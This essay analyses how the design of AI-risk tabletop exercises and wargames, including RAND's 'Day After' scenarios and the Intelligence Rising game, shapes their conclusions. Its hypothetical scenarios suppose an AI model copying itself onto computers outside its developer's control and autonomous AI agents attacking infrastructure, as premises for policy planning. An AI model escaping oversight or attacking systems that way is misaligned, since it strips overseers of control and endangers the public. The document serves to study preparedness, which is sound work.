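# How the guiding question shapes conclusions in AI risk tabletop exercises

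## What AI tabletop exercises are and how they reach conclusions

A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which participants, usually in assigned roles, discuss and decide how to respond to a scenario. Emergency services use the format to rehearse floods, epidemics and power failures. In the basic version described in *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a facilitator presents an emergency, brings participants up to the simulated present and then leaves the scenario unchanged while they discuss what they would do. Participants look for strengths and weaknesses in their plans and propose changes. Governments, research institutes and AI companies now hold such sessions on advanced AI, a subject with few past disasters to learn from.

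In a wargame, by contrast, each player's choices change the situation that opposing players face next. If one country's player cuts off another's supply of chips, the other starts the next round short of them. A facilitator, fixed rules or dice determine what each move achieves, a process designers call adjudication. The labels overlap in practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper on a game about competition to build powerful AI, distinguishes short decision games, tabletop exercises and full-scale wargames that can last several days, and counts most teaching games as tabletop exercises.

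Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for collecting judgements, often probabilities or dates, from experts and combining them, without roles or a story. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, the experts estimate either the probability of an event or the value of something that one could later measure. On AI, an organiser might ask for the chance that an AI-run cyberattack blacks out a capital city before 2030, or for the number of programmers that software firms will employ by then. In the Sheffield protocol, which the European Food Safety Authority describes in *Dietary reference values for sodium*, each expert first answers in private. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them, and agrees on what an impartial expert would reasonably conclude after hearing the discussion.

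*"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND, a US research institute, has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental work.) The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has its own exercise. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Maria Curi of Axios (2026) described executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms privately gaming out a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack on banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Many people in the industry told her that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

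Organisers run these exercises for different reasons. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) explains that academics use wargames to study rare events that leave little evidence to observe. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team, gives its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The companies in Curi's account are more self-interested. They want to shape the laws that American politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe, and their planning centres on educating members of Congress. Each exercise is built to answer a guiding question. A company that simulates the backlash to an attack will therefore learn more about the backlash than about how to prevent the attack, which would need an exercise with a different guiding question.

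### Four purposes and the conclusions they support

In a 2020 dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, Elizabeth Bartels sorted the games that inform policy into four types, which *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* summarises. The distinction is useful because each type can support a different kind of conclusion, and a report can easily include conclusions of a kind that its exercise could not support.

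A system exploration game draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. For example, if a chip specialist, a union official and a bank regulator play through an imagined year of rapid automation, the organisers learn which causes and effects these participants expect. The organisers can then report what the experts believe and list mechanisms to study. The game cannot show that those mechanisms are real, because the participants may all share the same mistake.

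An alternative conditions game examines how decisions differ under different circumstances. For example, one group of ministers might have a reliable test for dangerous AI models, while another group has no test but is otherwise in the same situation. Comparing the groups might show that ministers with the test waited longer before acting. The comparison needs several runs under each condition (a run is one complete playing by one group), because two groups of people will differ even under the same conditions.

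Innovation games are meant to produce options that break with the status quo. A single run can be enough, because an idea only has to come up once. If players think of an insurance pool for AI accidents, for instance, the organisers can report the idea, but they don't yet have evidence that the pool would work or that a real government would choose it.

In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what participants do against a standard set outside the game. For example, they might check whether a crisis team informed the regulator within a day, as its own plan requires. The organisers can conclude whether those participants met the standard, but not whether the standard is a good one.

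Problems arise when a report treats one type of game as another. A report that says "our players failed to coordinate, so governments are unprepared" is drawing a verdict from an exploration game, with no standard or comparison to support it. Bartels made a more modest claim for games in 2016, writing in War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* that broad questions tend to produce areas for later analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Those hypotheses still need testing. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that keeps an archive of wargames, likewise says that games are mainly valuable for understanding the choices that lead to an outcome, and that they do not predict what will happen.

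### One exercise from question to finding

Content enters an exercise at five points: the premises, the roles, the players' choices, the adjudication, and the note-taking and write-up. An invented example shows how much can enter at each point.

Suppose a small institute designs a tabletop exercise around this guiding question: what should a government do when an AI company reports that one of its models has copied itself onto computers outside the company's control? The staff write a two-page briefing. The starting situation, meaning the state of technology, politics and events when play begins, is a Monday in 2028. The time horizon is one week, which the players will cover in three rounds. The briefing also sets three premises, which the designers fix so that play cannot test them: the company's report is accurate, the copies are running in data centres in several countries, and the government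 has no legal power to order a private data centre to switch off.

The staff next choose the roster, or list of roles: a head of government, an interior minister, the head of the national cyber agency, the company's chief executive and the ambassador of an allied country. They leave out the owners of the data centres, mainly because the room is small, so nobody at the table can offer a shutdown on request.

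When play begins, the interior minister wants to order a shutdown. The cyber chief points out that, according to the briefing, no such power exists. Parliament cannot create one in the week available. At the start of the second round, the facilitator introduces an inject, which is new information that organisers bring in during play. A newspaper now has the story, and the players hurry. Then, in a move nobody planned, the chief executive refuses to hand over technical details of the model until the government promises not to prosecute.

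Designers can also influence players' choices through the options they provide. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players act as senior US officials and discuss courses of action that RAND's account of one scenario describes as "presented by their staffs". An option the staff has already listed is easier to choose than one a player would have to invent.

In the second round of the invented exercise, the players ask the allied country to shut down the copies on its soil. No rule covers this, so the facilitator decides that the ally needs four days, and by then the copies have moved. Another facilitator might have let the request succeed by the afternoon, and the third round would have been about something else. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* acknowledges that its facilitators had biases. The Hoover Institution points out that organisations have also changed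 the rules of wargames to influence the outcome.

One staff member records the players' decisions but few of their arguments. A second group plays the next day and reaches much the same conclusions. The institute then reports that players in both runs concluded that the government lacked the legal power to contain an escaped model, and that parliament should create it. The report mentions the chief executive's demand in one line near the end. In a real series, the record can be even thinner. For Intelligence Rising, the game that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on, facilitators filed notes for only 17 of 43 games.

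Much of the finding was built into the exercise. The briefing stated the lack of legal power, the roster ruled out voluntary help from the data centres, the one-week horizon ruled out a new law, and the facilitator ruled out the ally. The agreement between the two runs adds very little, because both groups read the same two pages. Parliament may well need to act, but a lawyer could establish that better by reading the statutes than ten people could in two afternoons. The players' own contribution, which the write-up nearly left out, was the bargaining over prosecution, which suggests a hypothesis worth taking to real companies.

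In this example several people share the work, so one might object to what another has done. Organisers who use language models can lose that check. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, observes that a model can play the actors, write branches of the scenario, adjudicate unclear moves and summarise the lessons, so that its output determines both what an actor attempts and what happens next. Matlin argues that no such wargame should inform policy without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that others can inspect. The paper does not measure the problem, but the worry follows fairly directly from the five entry points, because a model used at four of them can introduce the same bias at each.

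### Framing, anchoring and declared premises

Designers can push a result in at least three ways that are easy to confuse, and each calls for a different remedy.

Framing is the way a question or situation is presented, including what it takes for granted and what it leaves out. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that every "Day After" scenario confronts players with an acute crisis for US national or economic security. Players facing a security crisis will probably talk about rivals, secrecy and speed, even though nothing about the framing is hidden or false. If the same technology were presented as a public health or employment issue, they would probably discuss different things.

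A declared premise is narrower. In one RAND scenario, as Girven recounts, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Because the organisers state this as part of the story, careful readers will not take the exercise as evidence that China will do this, and any reader can ask how far the conclusions depend on it.

Anchoring is the pull of a first number, story or option on later judgements, even when it carries little information. In the standard demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people estimated percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own answer.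 The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. The 55-point gap between arbitrary starting points produced a 20-point gap between the medians, more than a third as large. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and adjusted upwards by far too little. A group in a tabletop exercise that settles on an account of the crisis in its first ten minutes may likewise revise that account too little.

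In a third result from the same paper, most participants preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, with the marble put back after each draw, rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48 per cent of the time and the second wins 50 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring on the high chance of each step. A scenario is also a chain of steps, so players who found each step believable may leave with too much confidence in the whole chain.

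Expertise only partly protects against these biases. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases when they think intuitively. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, lists anchoring on irrelevant information as a common cause of poor expert judgement. However, the wheel experiment tested individual estimates of a number that most people did not know. It did not measure how strongly a briefing or a list of options influences a group of specialists arguing about policy.

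The experiment does show why anchoring is hard to detect. No single answer looked wrong, since someone who said 45 per cent could have been making an honest guess and probably thought so. The effect was visible only because a second group had started from a different number, and most exercises have no such group. Readers can see a declared premise in the briefing, and they can often work out the framing by imagining how else the organisers might have put the question. But if every run began from the same place, the report contains almost nothing that would reveal an anchor.

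### Discovered in play or settled by the design

The result of an exercise may therefore be something the players discovered or something the design had settled before they began, and the two can look identical in writing. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran into this problem with a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with a long and fierce border dispute. They conclude that nobody knows where the escalation comes from. In such a game, it could come from something in the models, from the dispute they were given, or from rules that reward whoever moves first.

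A rough test is whether the players could have reached the opposite conclusion. In the invented exercise they could not, because no sequence of choices would have led either group to report that existing legal powers were enough. Most real cases are less clear-cut. A design usually makes some endings more likely without excluding the rest, and one set of identical runs cannot show how much more likely it makes them.

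This matters little for some uses, such as practice. A crisis team can accept an invented emergency as given and still find out that two of its members can't reach each other at night. It matters much more when organisers present their runs as evidence about the world. Girven describes the RAND sessions both as rehearsal and as "a growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI. The 52 runs he counts drew on nine scenarios, so they directly show how people reason within those scenarios.

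## Writing the guiding question

The wording of a guiding question limits the answers before the exercise begins. Most guiding questions in AI exercises take one of five forms. The table applies each form to the same imagined event, in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) shut down a country's payment system for a week.

| Guiding question | Example | What an answer looks like | What it leaves out |
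|---|---|---|---|
| What would happen? | What would happen during the week without payments? | A sequence of events, with the causes players gave for them | Whether the shutdown is likely, and what anyone ought to do |
| What should this actor do? | What should the finance minister do on the first day? | A recommendation to the minister | Steps that only somebody else could take |
| Does this strategy survive? | Would the central bank's plan to fall back on cash last the week? | Yes, no, or the point at which the plan breaks | A better plan that nobody brought along |
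| What would have prevented this? | What would have kept the agents out? | Earlier measures, and who would have had to take them | How to cope once prevention has failed |
| How likely is it? | What is the chance of such a shutdown before 2030? | A number or a range | What to do about it |

The first form can reveal only the participants' beliefs about cause and effect, as in any system exploration game, even though this form looks the most open.

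Organisers learn more from testing a strategy when it fails than when it holds. Suppose the plan to fall back on cash fails on the second day because the vans that deliver the cash need electronic payment for fuel. The organisers have found a weakness they can check with the van company the next morning. If the plan holds, they have learned only that these players did not find a way to break it.

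Role-players are not in a good position to judge how likely the scenario's event is, because they have spent the whole session treating it as fact. Organisers who need a probability estimate should ask for it separately, preferably before anyone reads the scenario.

An exercise can use several forms of the guiding question, in different rounds or with different groups, as long as the report presents each answer with the question that prompted it.

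### The questions behind RAND's "Day After" series

RAND's "Day After" exercises on AGI are a good main case because RAND has published the questions along with the findings. The method predates these exercises. *Strategic Information Warfare*, a RAND study of attacks on information systems, adopted it from earlier exercises on nuclear proliferation. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes RAND Europe's later use of the method with senior officials.

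*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version as a two-hour tabletop exercise for ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation. The players usually form a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, though some groups play as themselves. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. RAND also runs the series for people outside government. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers their factual questions, and the facilitator then leads them through objectives, options and consequences. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response.

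The analysts have three research questions of their own:

1. Which key issues were the participants trying to make sense of, and what information did they look for?
2. Which capabilities did they wish they had?
3. Which playbooks, meaning plans for a particular kind of event, would somebody need to write and test beforehand?

A notetaker listens for exactly these things, recording both what participants ask for outright and what their discussion implies would have been useful. Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes across runs and write up the common points under the same three categories. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks from four runs of Robot Insurgency.

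The players and the analysts are therefore answering different questions. The players advise the president, while the analysts work out what the advisers lacked. If a player says the existing emergency plan would work well, the notetaker may write that down, but it has no obvious place in the report, whereas a complaint about the same plan could go under any of the three categories. The notetaker's template is often better evidence of what an exercise was designed to find out than the question on the cover.

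RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* also gives the whole initiative a broader key question, which is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. A government might respond with a treaty, a tax, a research programme or nothing at all. Some of these responses become much less likely once the designers turn "the emergence of AGI" into an acute crisis and "the US government" into a meeting of security officials. Few people would propose a tax in such a meeting, and the analysts have no category for inaction.

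### Three scenarios and what players added

Smith and colleagues built Robot Insurgency to study how the US government should prepare for and respond to large cyberattacks that AI agents assist or carry out, whether a state controls the agents or nobody does. In the first turn, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and the attackers are unknown. A week later, officials learn that autonomous AI agents with unknown motives are responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

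The report's first takeaway is that the government needs to be able to work out quickly who carried out such an attack. This is largely a result of the exercise's design. The designers withheld the culprit's identity and listed that uncertainty among the decisions for the first turn, so any group would have spent time on it.

The players added an account of how much depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. The scenario already included military options against suspected states, but the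 players appear to have identified the conflict between the options themselves. This conflict also led them to look for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

Other findings depend much more on the question. Many participants thought current capabilities would not be enough, and every group wanted a way to shut down particular machines, backups for critical infrastructure and some means of counterattacking the AI. But the designers had already placed the agents throughout the world's networks, and the analysts were recording which capabilities were missing, so it would have been very surprising if a group had needed nothing new. Smith and colleagues acknowledge part of this by linking the participants' pessimism to how far the agents had spread in the scenario.

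Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and members of each disagreed about what citizens should do. Some favoured a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others expected vigilantes to wreck equipment that the country would need to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question. This dispute is more informative than the agreement that the government needs a messaging plan, because the analysts were looking for plans. People who had read the same briefing came to opposite views on the role of civilians, so the briefing cannot have decided the matter. Officials could debate this decision in advance, though the dispute doesn't show who was right.

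The use of backcasting in some runs suggests what a different guiding question might have brought up. In those runs, the facilitator also asked players to work back from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it. Smith and colleagues report concerns about civil rights from two runs in which players used backcasting to discuss building shutdown switches into many kinds of product. Players in the middle of an attack just wish they had a shutdown switch, but when they imagine installing it in millions of machines during an ordinary year, they start to think about who could misuse it. Two runs are thin evidence, but a designer would expect this effect.

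The question in the second scenario invites a different kind of list, one of ways to help an AI company. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs that begin with the Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year. In the second turn, a leading American AI company passes a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These are sensible replies to a company that has asked for help. If the company had asked for permission to continue, the players would probably have spent more time on conditions.

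Participants in Two Moonshots disagreed even about the definition of AGI, and their definitions affected how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that was fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The designers had presented the situation as a race, but some players still argued for slowing it down, so the framing did not determine every player's recommendation. A count of recommendations across the six runs would be of little use to a policymaker because it would depend on how many people with each definition happened to attend.

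*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) had the most data of the three, with ten runs and 119 participants. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus has escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the capability the government needed most. They may be right, but they had been asked to imagine themselves in a pandemic. Nobody asked them whether the same money would do more good if spent on preventing one, so a planner can't use their answer to make that comparison.

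The participants' disagreements are again more useful. They debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The two debates are presumably connected, because if AI adds only a little to what skilled people can already do, restricting models achieves less and finding dangerous groups by older methods matters more. Experts could investigate how much AI adds without any role-play.

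Running an exercise more times does not widen its guiding question. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which summarises the centre's broader work on planning, concludes that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. This is very plausible, but the sessions add less support for it than their number suggests, because putting people in a sudden crisis and recording what they wish they had prepared will support this conclusion almost regardless of what the players say.

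### What the preparedness defence covers

RAND's reply to such doubts, made by Girven, is that the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues study crises because they think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policy made in advance. AGI's effects could be very large, but nobody can say what form they will take, so Smith and colleagues expect policy to develop in response to crises and incidents. That leaves contingency planning as something officials can usefully do now. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) makes a related argument that events could force leaders to respond this decade, whatever they believe about AI's prospects, and that ideas that look unnecessary today may look obvious in hindsight.

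Saying that an exercise is for practice is a good answer to the complaint that its scenario is far-fetched, since people can practise on an invented emergency. It also excuses incomplete lists. Smith and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and they will not judge which policies are best until they have run each scenario many more times.

The case for disclaiming prediction is much weaker when officials have to choose between preparations. A government with a limited budget might have to decide between a back channel to China about rogue AI, which the Robot Insurgency players wanted, and the disease surveillance that came first in Viral Uplift. That choice depends partly on how likely each crisis is and how much each measure would reduce the harm. Answering RAND's three research questions would not give officials either estimate. An organiser who recommends spending is therefore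 making an unstated prediction, even if they disclaim prediction.

The fact that players want a capability is also poor evidence that it would work. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to counterattack the AI agents and suggested options as severe as electromagnetic pulse weapons, which knock out electronics. The exercise did not test whether these weapons would stop the agents or only black out the cities they were in. Smith and colleagues plan to address part of this problem in later runs, where they may give players the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or better protected infrastructure, and see how much it helps. They are also considering giving players finished playbooks to criticise. Both changes would move the series from "What should this actor do?" towards "Does this strategy survive?", so an exercise could show that a strategy fails.

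The exercises assume that policy will come through crises, so they cannot provide evidence for it. That forecast may well be correct, since governments have often acted on new technologies only after an accident. But if legislators do pass substantial rules before a crisis, they will need research on which rules work, and a series of exercises about the day after a crisis will offer them little.

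Organisers also can't fully control what participants take away. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) argues that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and therefore make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. Its example is scientists working on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, who drew public attention to remote risks of contamination and quickly regretted it. According to one account quoted in the paper, many people in the debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A senior official who has spent two hours fighting rogue AI agents in an exercise has had a far more vivid experience than a newspaper reader, and a sentence about preparedness in the final report may not undo its effect.

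### How little people notice missing branches

Experiments with fault trees suggest that readers will find it much harder than they might expect to correct for a narrow question by reminding themselves that it left things out. *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper) describes a fault tree as a way of sorting the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. Engineers use fault trees to assess nuclear reactors, but the experiments used one about a car that won't start.

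Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment with three groups of college students. One group saw a full tree with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The other two groups each saw a pruned tree with only three of the named branches and the catch-all. Everyone then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start and estimated how many of the delays each branch accounted for.

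Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 delays under "all other problems" and 39 under starting, ignition and mischief combined. Students whose tree omitted those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", since that category covered everything not listed, but they put only about 16 there. They attributed about 84 delays to the causes still listed (batteries, fuel and other engine problems), compared with about 53 in the full tree. About four fifths of the 39 delays from the missing branches therefore ended up under the wrong causes.

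The instructions had warned the students that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities, so a similar warning in a briefing or report is unlikely to be enough.

A second experiment gave the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures were less likely overall. An incomplete list can therefore distort both how people divide up a danger and how large they think it is. In a repeat of the study, professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

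Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree mainly because of availability, meaning that they fail to bring those causes to mind. Ambiguous categories made the underestimation worse. To test whether people also trust whoever drew the tree and assume that anything important is on it, they varied how credible the story behind the tree was, but could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility. This implies that players who distrust the organisers of an exercise will not be much better protected than players who trust them, because both need somebody to mention the missing possibility.

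Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, work with a theory that puts this into a formula. In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and each description A has some support s(A), the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People give a catch-all alternative such as "somebody else" less support than they would give its members in total if the members were listed and judged separately. With four possibilities, A, B, C and D, the support for "not A" is w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)), where s is the support for each possibility judged separately and w is usually less than 1.

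Suppose that four suspects for a cyberattack each have a support of 1. A player who weighed all four properly would give each 25 per cent. If the player instead considers China against "somebody else", and w is 0.6, the catch-all has a support of 1.8 instead of 3, and the probability for China rises to 1/2.8, or about 36 per cent. If asked about each suspect this way, the player would give four answers that add up to 143 per cent. The inflation seems to come from the catch-all and not from a general preference for whichever possibility comes first, because judgements that set one named possibility against another typically add up to 100 per cent.

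The weight w also appears to fall as the evidence for the named possibility grows. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects. When the text contained more incriminating evidence about every suspect, the five probabilities added up to a total further above 100 per cent. A detailed briefing about a rogue AI could have a similar effect and lead players to neglect explanations that it does not mention. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test tabletop exercises.

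In all these experiments, people wrote down estimates rather than arguing over decisions. A group has the advantage that one person who remembers the ignition can tell the others. But it also has more omissions to notice, because the list of suspects, the staff's courses of action and the notetaker's categories can each leave out a branch. The mechanics' results show that experts don't reliably notice such omissions.

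### Rewriting a question

Before the exercise, designers can draft the question, list the answers it rules out, and then rewrite it. Listing the excluded answers is hard because designers, like the mechanics, can easily overlook what is missing. It helps to examine the question a few words at a time and name each excluded answer separately, since a catch-all such as "other causes" will get too little attention. It also helps to ask someone outside the project for a list before showing them the designers' own.

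Take the question "How should the government respond to a rogue AI?"

- "How should" calls for action. It rules out the answer that waiting would be best, and the answer that nobody yet knows enough to choose.
- "The government" makes one actor responsible. It rules out steps by the AI's developer, the owners of data centres or other countries, and it hides any conflict between ministries.
- "Respond" puts everyone after the event. It rules out prevention and earlier detection.
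- "A rogue AI" settles the cause. It rules out a state or a criminal gang that is steering the AI, an ordinary software fault and a false alarm. It also suggests hostility, although a model might be copying itself because of a careless instruction and stop as soon as someone withdraws it.

The designers need to let back in only the answers that matter for how they will use the result. Suppose a national cyber agency wants to practise the first two days of its response. It can keep the cause fixed as a declared premise and leave out prevention. But it cannot switch off private data centres by itself, and it might make things worse by acting too early, so the question has to allow for action by others and for waiting. The question could be: "A company reports that one of its models is running on computers outside its control. Over the next 48 hours, what should the agency do, what does it need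 others to do, and when would it do better to wait?"

A ministry with money to spend needs a different question, such as "Of the measures that government, developers or data-centre owners could take this year, which would make it harder for a model to escape, or easier to find it afterwards, and which would make no difference?" The last clause gives the notetaker a place to record that a popular measure failed.

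A parliamentary committee may doubt that officials would recognise a rogue AI. An exercise to test this needs a guiding question that leaves out the cause, such as "Power and water systems are failing in several cities. What do officials conclude in the first week, on what evidence, and what do they do while they are unsure?" The organisers would also have to keep AI out of the invitation and the title, because players who arrive for a session on rogue AI have a strong hint about the cause even if the first briefing doesn't mention it.

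Each new version also excludes something, so the designers should list the exclusions again. The agency's version still assumes the company's report is accurate, and the committee's version still starts after the damage has begun. If the designers kept widening the question, they would lose the specific hypotheses that Bartels credited to focused questions, so two narrow exercises will often be better than one that tries to cover everything.

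Before settling on the wording, the designers can write two opposite headlines for the final report and check that play could lead to either. For the agency, these might be "Officials could not act in time without new powers" and "Officials contained the model with the powers they had". If the designers cannot describe how play could lead to the second, they should revise the question further or present the first as an assumption. They can state any remaining exclusions plainly beside the question in the briefing and the report, for example, "We assumed that the company was telling the truth, and we did not ask how to prevent the escape."

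## Choosing the roles and the people who play them

Once designers have a guiding question, they choose which actors need roles to answer it. A role gives an actor goals, moves that the rules allow and a chance to speak in the discussion. If an actor has no role, the facilitator decides what it does. The data-centre owners in the invented exercise, for example, had no role, so they could neither offer nor refuse a shutdown.

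A role can also be incomplete. A union official who may speak but cannot call a strike will change little. A central bank that follows a written rule can raise interest rates, but other players cannot persuade it not to. If the briefing gives a chief executive no goals, the player will supply some, which may come from experience running a company or from films.

Some actors have to stay in the background, because each extra player leaves less time for the others. In a two-hour session, twelve players have at most ten minutes each. But leaving an actor out limits what the players can learn about it. *No Man's Land*, a game by the investment firm Lux Capital about how AI will change the way the United States buys military technology, has eight roles in American AI companies, politics and the defence sector. The players have to weigh competition between great powers against other threats, but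 nobody plays a rival power. They can argue about what China would do next, but their expectations are never tested against the choices of someone playing China.

### The roster and the guest list

Readers can easily confuse the players' backgrounds with the roles they play. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes a description that lists the two separately, for five exercises on how an American president might abuse power, which were not about AI. The 175 participants included former governors, retired generals, labour leaders, faith leaders and business executives. They played cabinet secretaries, police, the military chain of command, Congress, the courts and the news media, among others. A labour leader may therefore have played a judge, which would have brought that person's experience to the exercise without adding a union to the roles.

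The same distinction applies to RAND's "Day After" series. Girven counts researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players, as well as policymakers. In the runs that simulate a meeting of the president's security advisers, an industry leader might play the Treasury secretary. This player can usefully tell the others how companies tend to react, but no company in the exercise can turn down a request, threaten to move abroad or make an offer of its own. A varied mix of players is therefore weak evidence that an exercise represented many interests.

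A varied set of roles can also hide how similar the players are. If ten economists play ten different countries, the organisers will learn what economists expect those countries to do.

### Four teams in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a good case for studying both choices because *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes the roster, the players and the findings in some detail. The game began as free-form role-play and got its first full set of rules at a workshop in Oxford in 2019. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design it, facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

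The standard game has four teams, usually of two or three people each. One team plays the United States, one plays China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. A turn covers about two years. In each turn, a team takes two policy actions, worded however it likes, and divides its AI research capacity among projects. Teams commit to their decisions before they know what the others have chosen, and they can keep either kind of decision secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' decisions together.

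Teams do research to move up a technology tree, which shows the earlier advances that each new one requires. In the online version, one lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which in the game means AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New applications also bring "concerns", which are harmful side effects that teams can use their actions to reduce.

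Teams have scores for military power, cyber power, influence and money. A team can win by building a lasting lead in one of these or by developing radically transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team deploys that AI without enough safety work. A dice roll typically determines whether the work was enough.

The three facilitators separately listed what they had noticed over the four years, then grouped their lists in a session led by Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated the games. Their findings are mostly recollections of what usually or often happened, with few counts.

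Companies in the game almost always raced each other when research was public. But the game starts from conditions that resemble a race and rewards teams for getting ahead, so a group that declined to compete would have had little to do. The finding that governments were slow and reactive also depends heavily on the rules. The designers set the game up so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. Real governments are slow too, but they can take more than one policy action a year, while a state team had only two for two years of events.

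Some government teams chose to use their few actions on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons, though the rules did not tell them to, while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching the top of the tree. The facilitators also saw government players struggle to think of inventive regulations, which suggests that such players need policy specialists to consult.

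The formation of national blocs is better evidence about the players. In a game with two states and one company from each, the four teams can pair off in three ways: by nationality, states against companies, or each state with the other's company. The players repeatedly chose nationality. Those playing China and the Chinese company spent most of their turns around the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams. The roster made this easier by giving each company one home government and leaving out every other country. A company with large factories in Vietnam and customers in Germany would have had more reasons to hesitate before siding with its home government.

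Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity defected. The facilitators conclude that cooperation mostly came about when governments imposed it, through nationalisation or public-private partnerships. But hardly anyone else in the game could have brought it about. No team played an inspectorate, an insurer or a third country that could mediate. The game counted researchers, who in a real company can resign or talk to a journalist, as part of a research score that the teams tried to increase.

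The moves allowed to a role can also build a conclusion into the exercise. The facilitators report that complete nationalisation of AI companies was acceptable in China but not in the West. When the American team tried it, the facilitators required extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. This is a sensible reading of American politics, but the facilitators supplied it themselves, so finding it again in the results does not support it.

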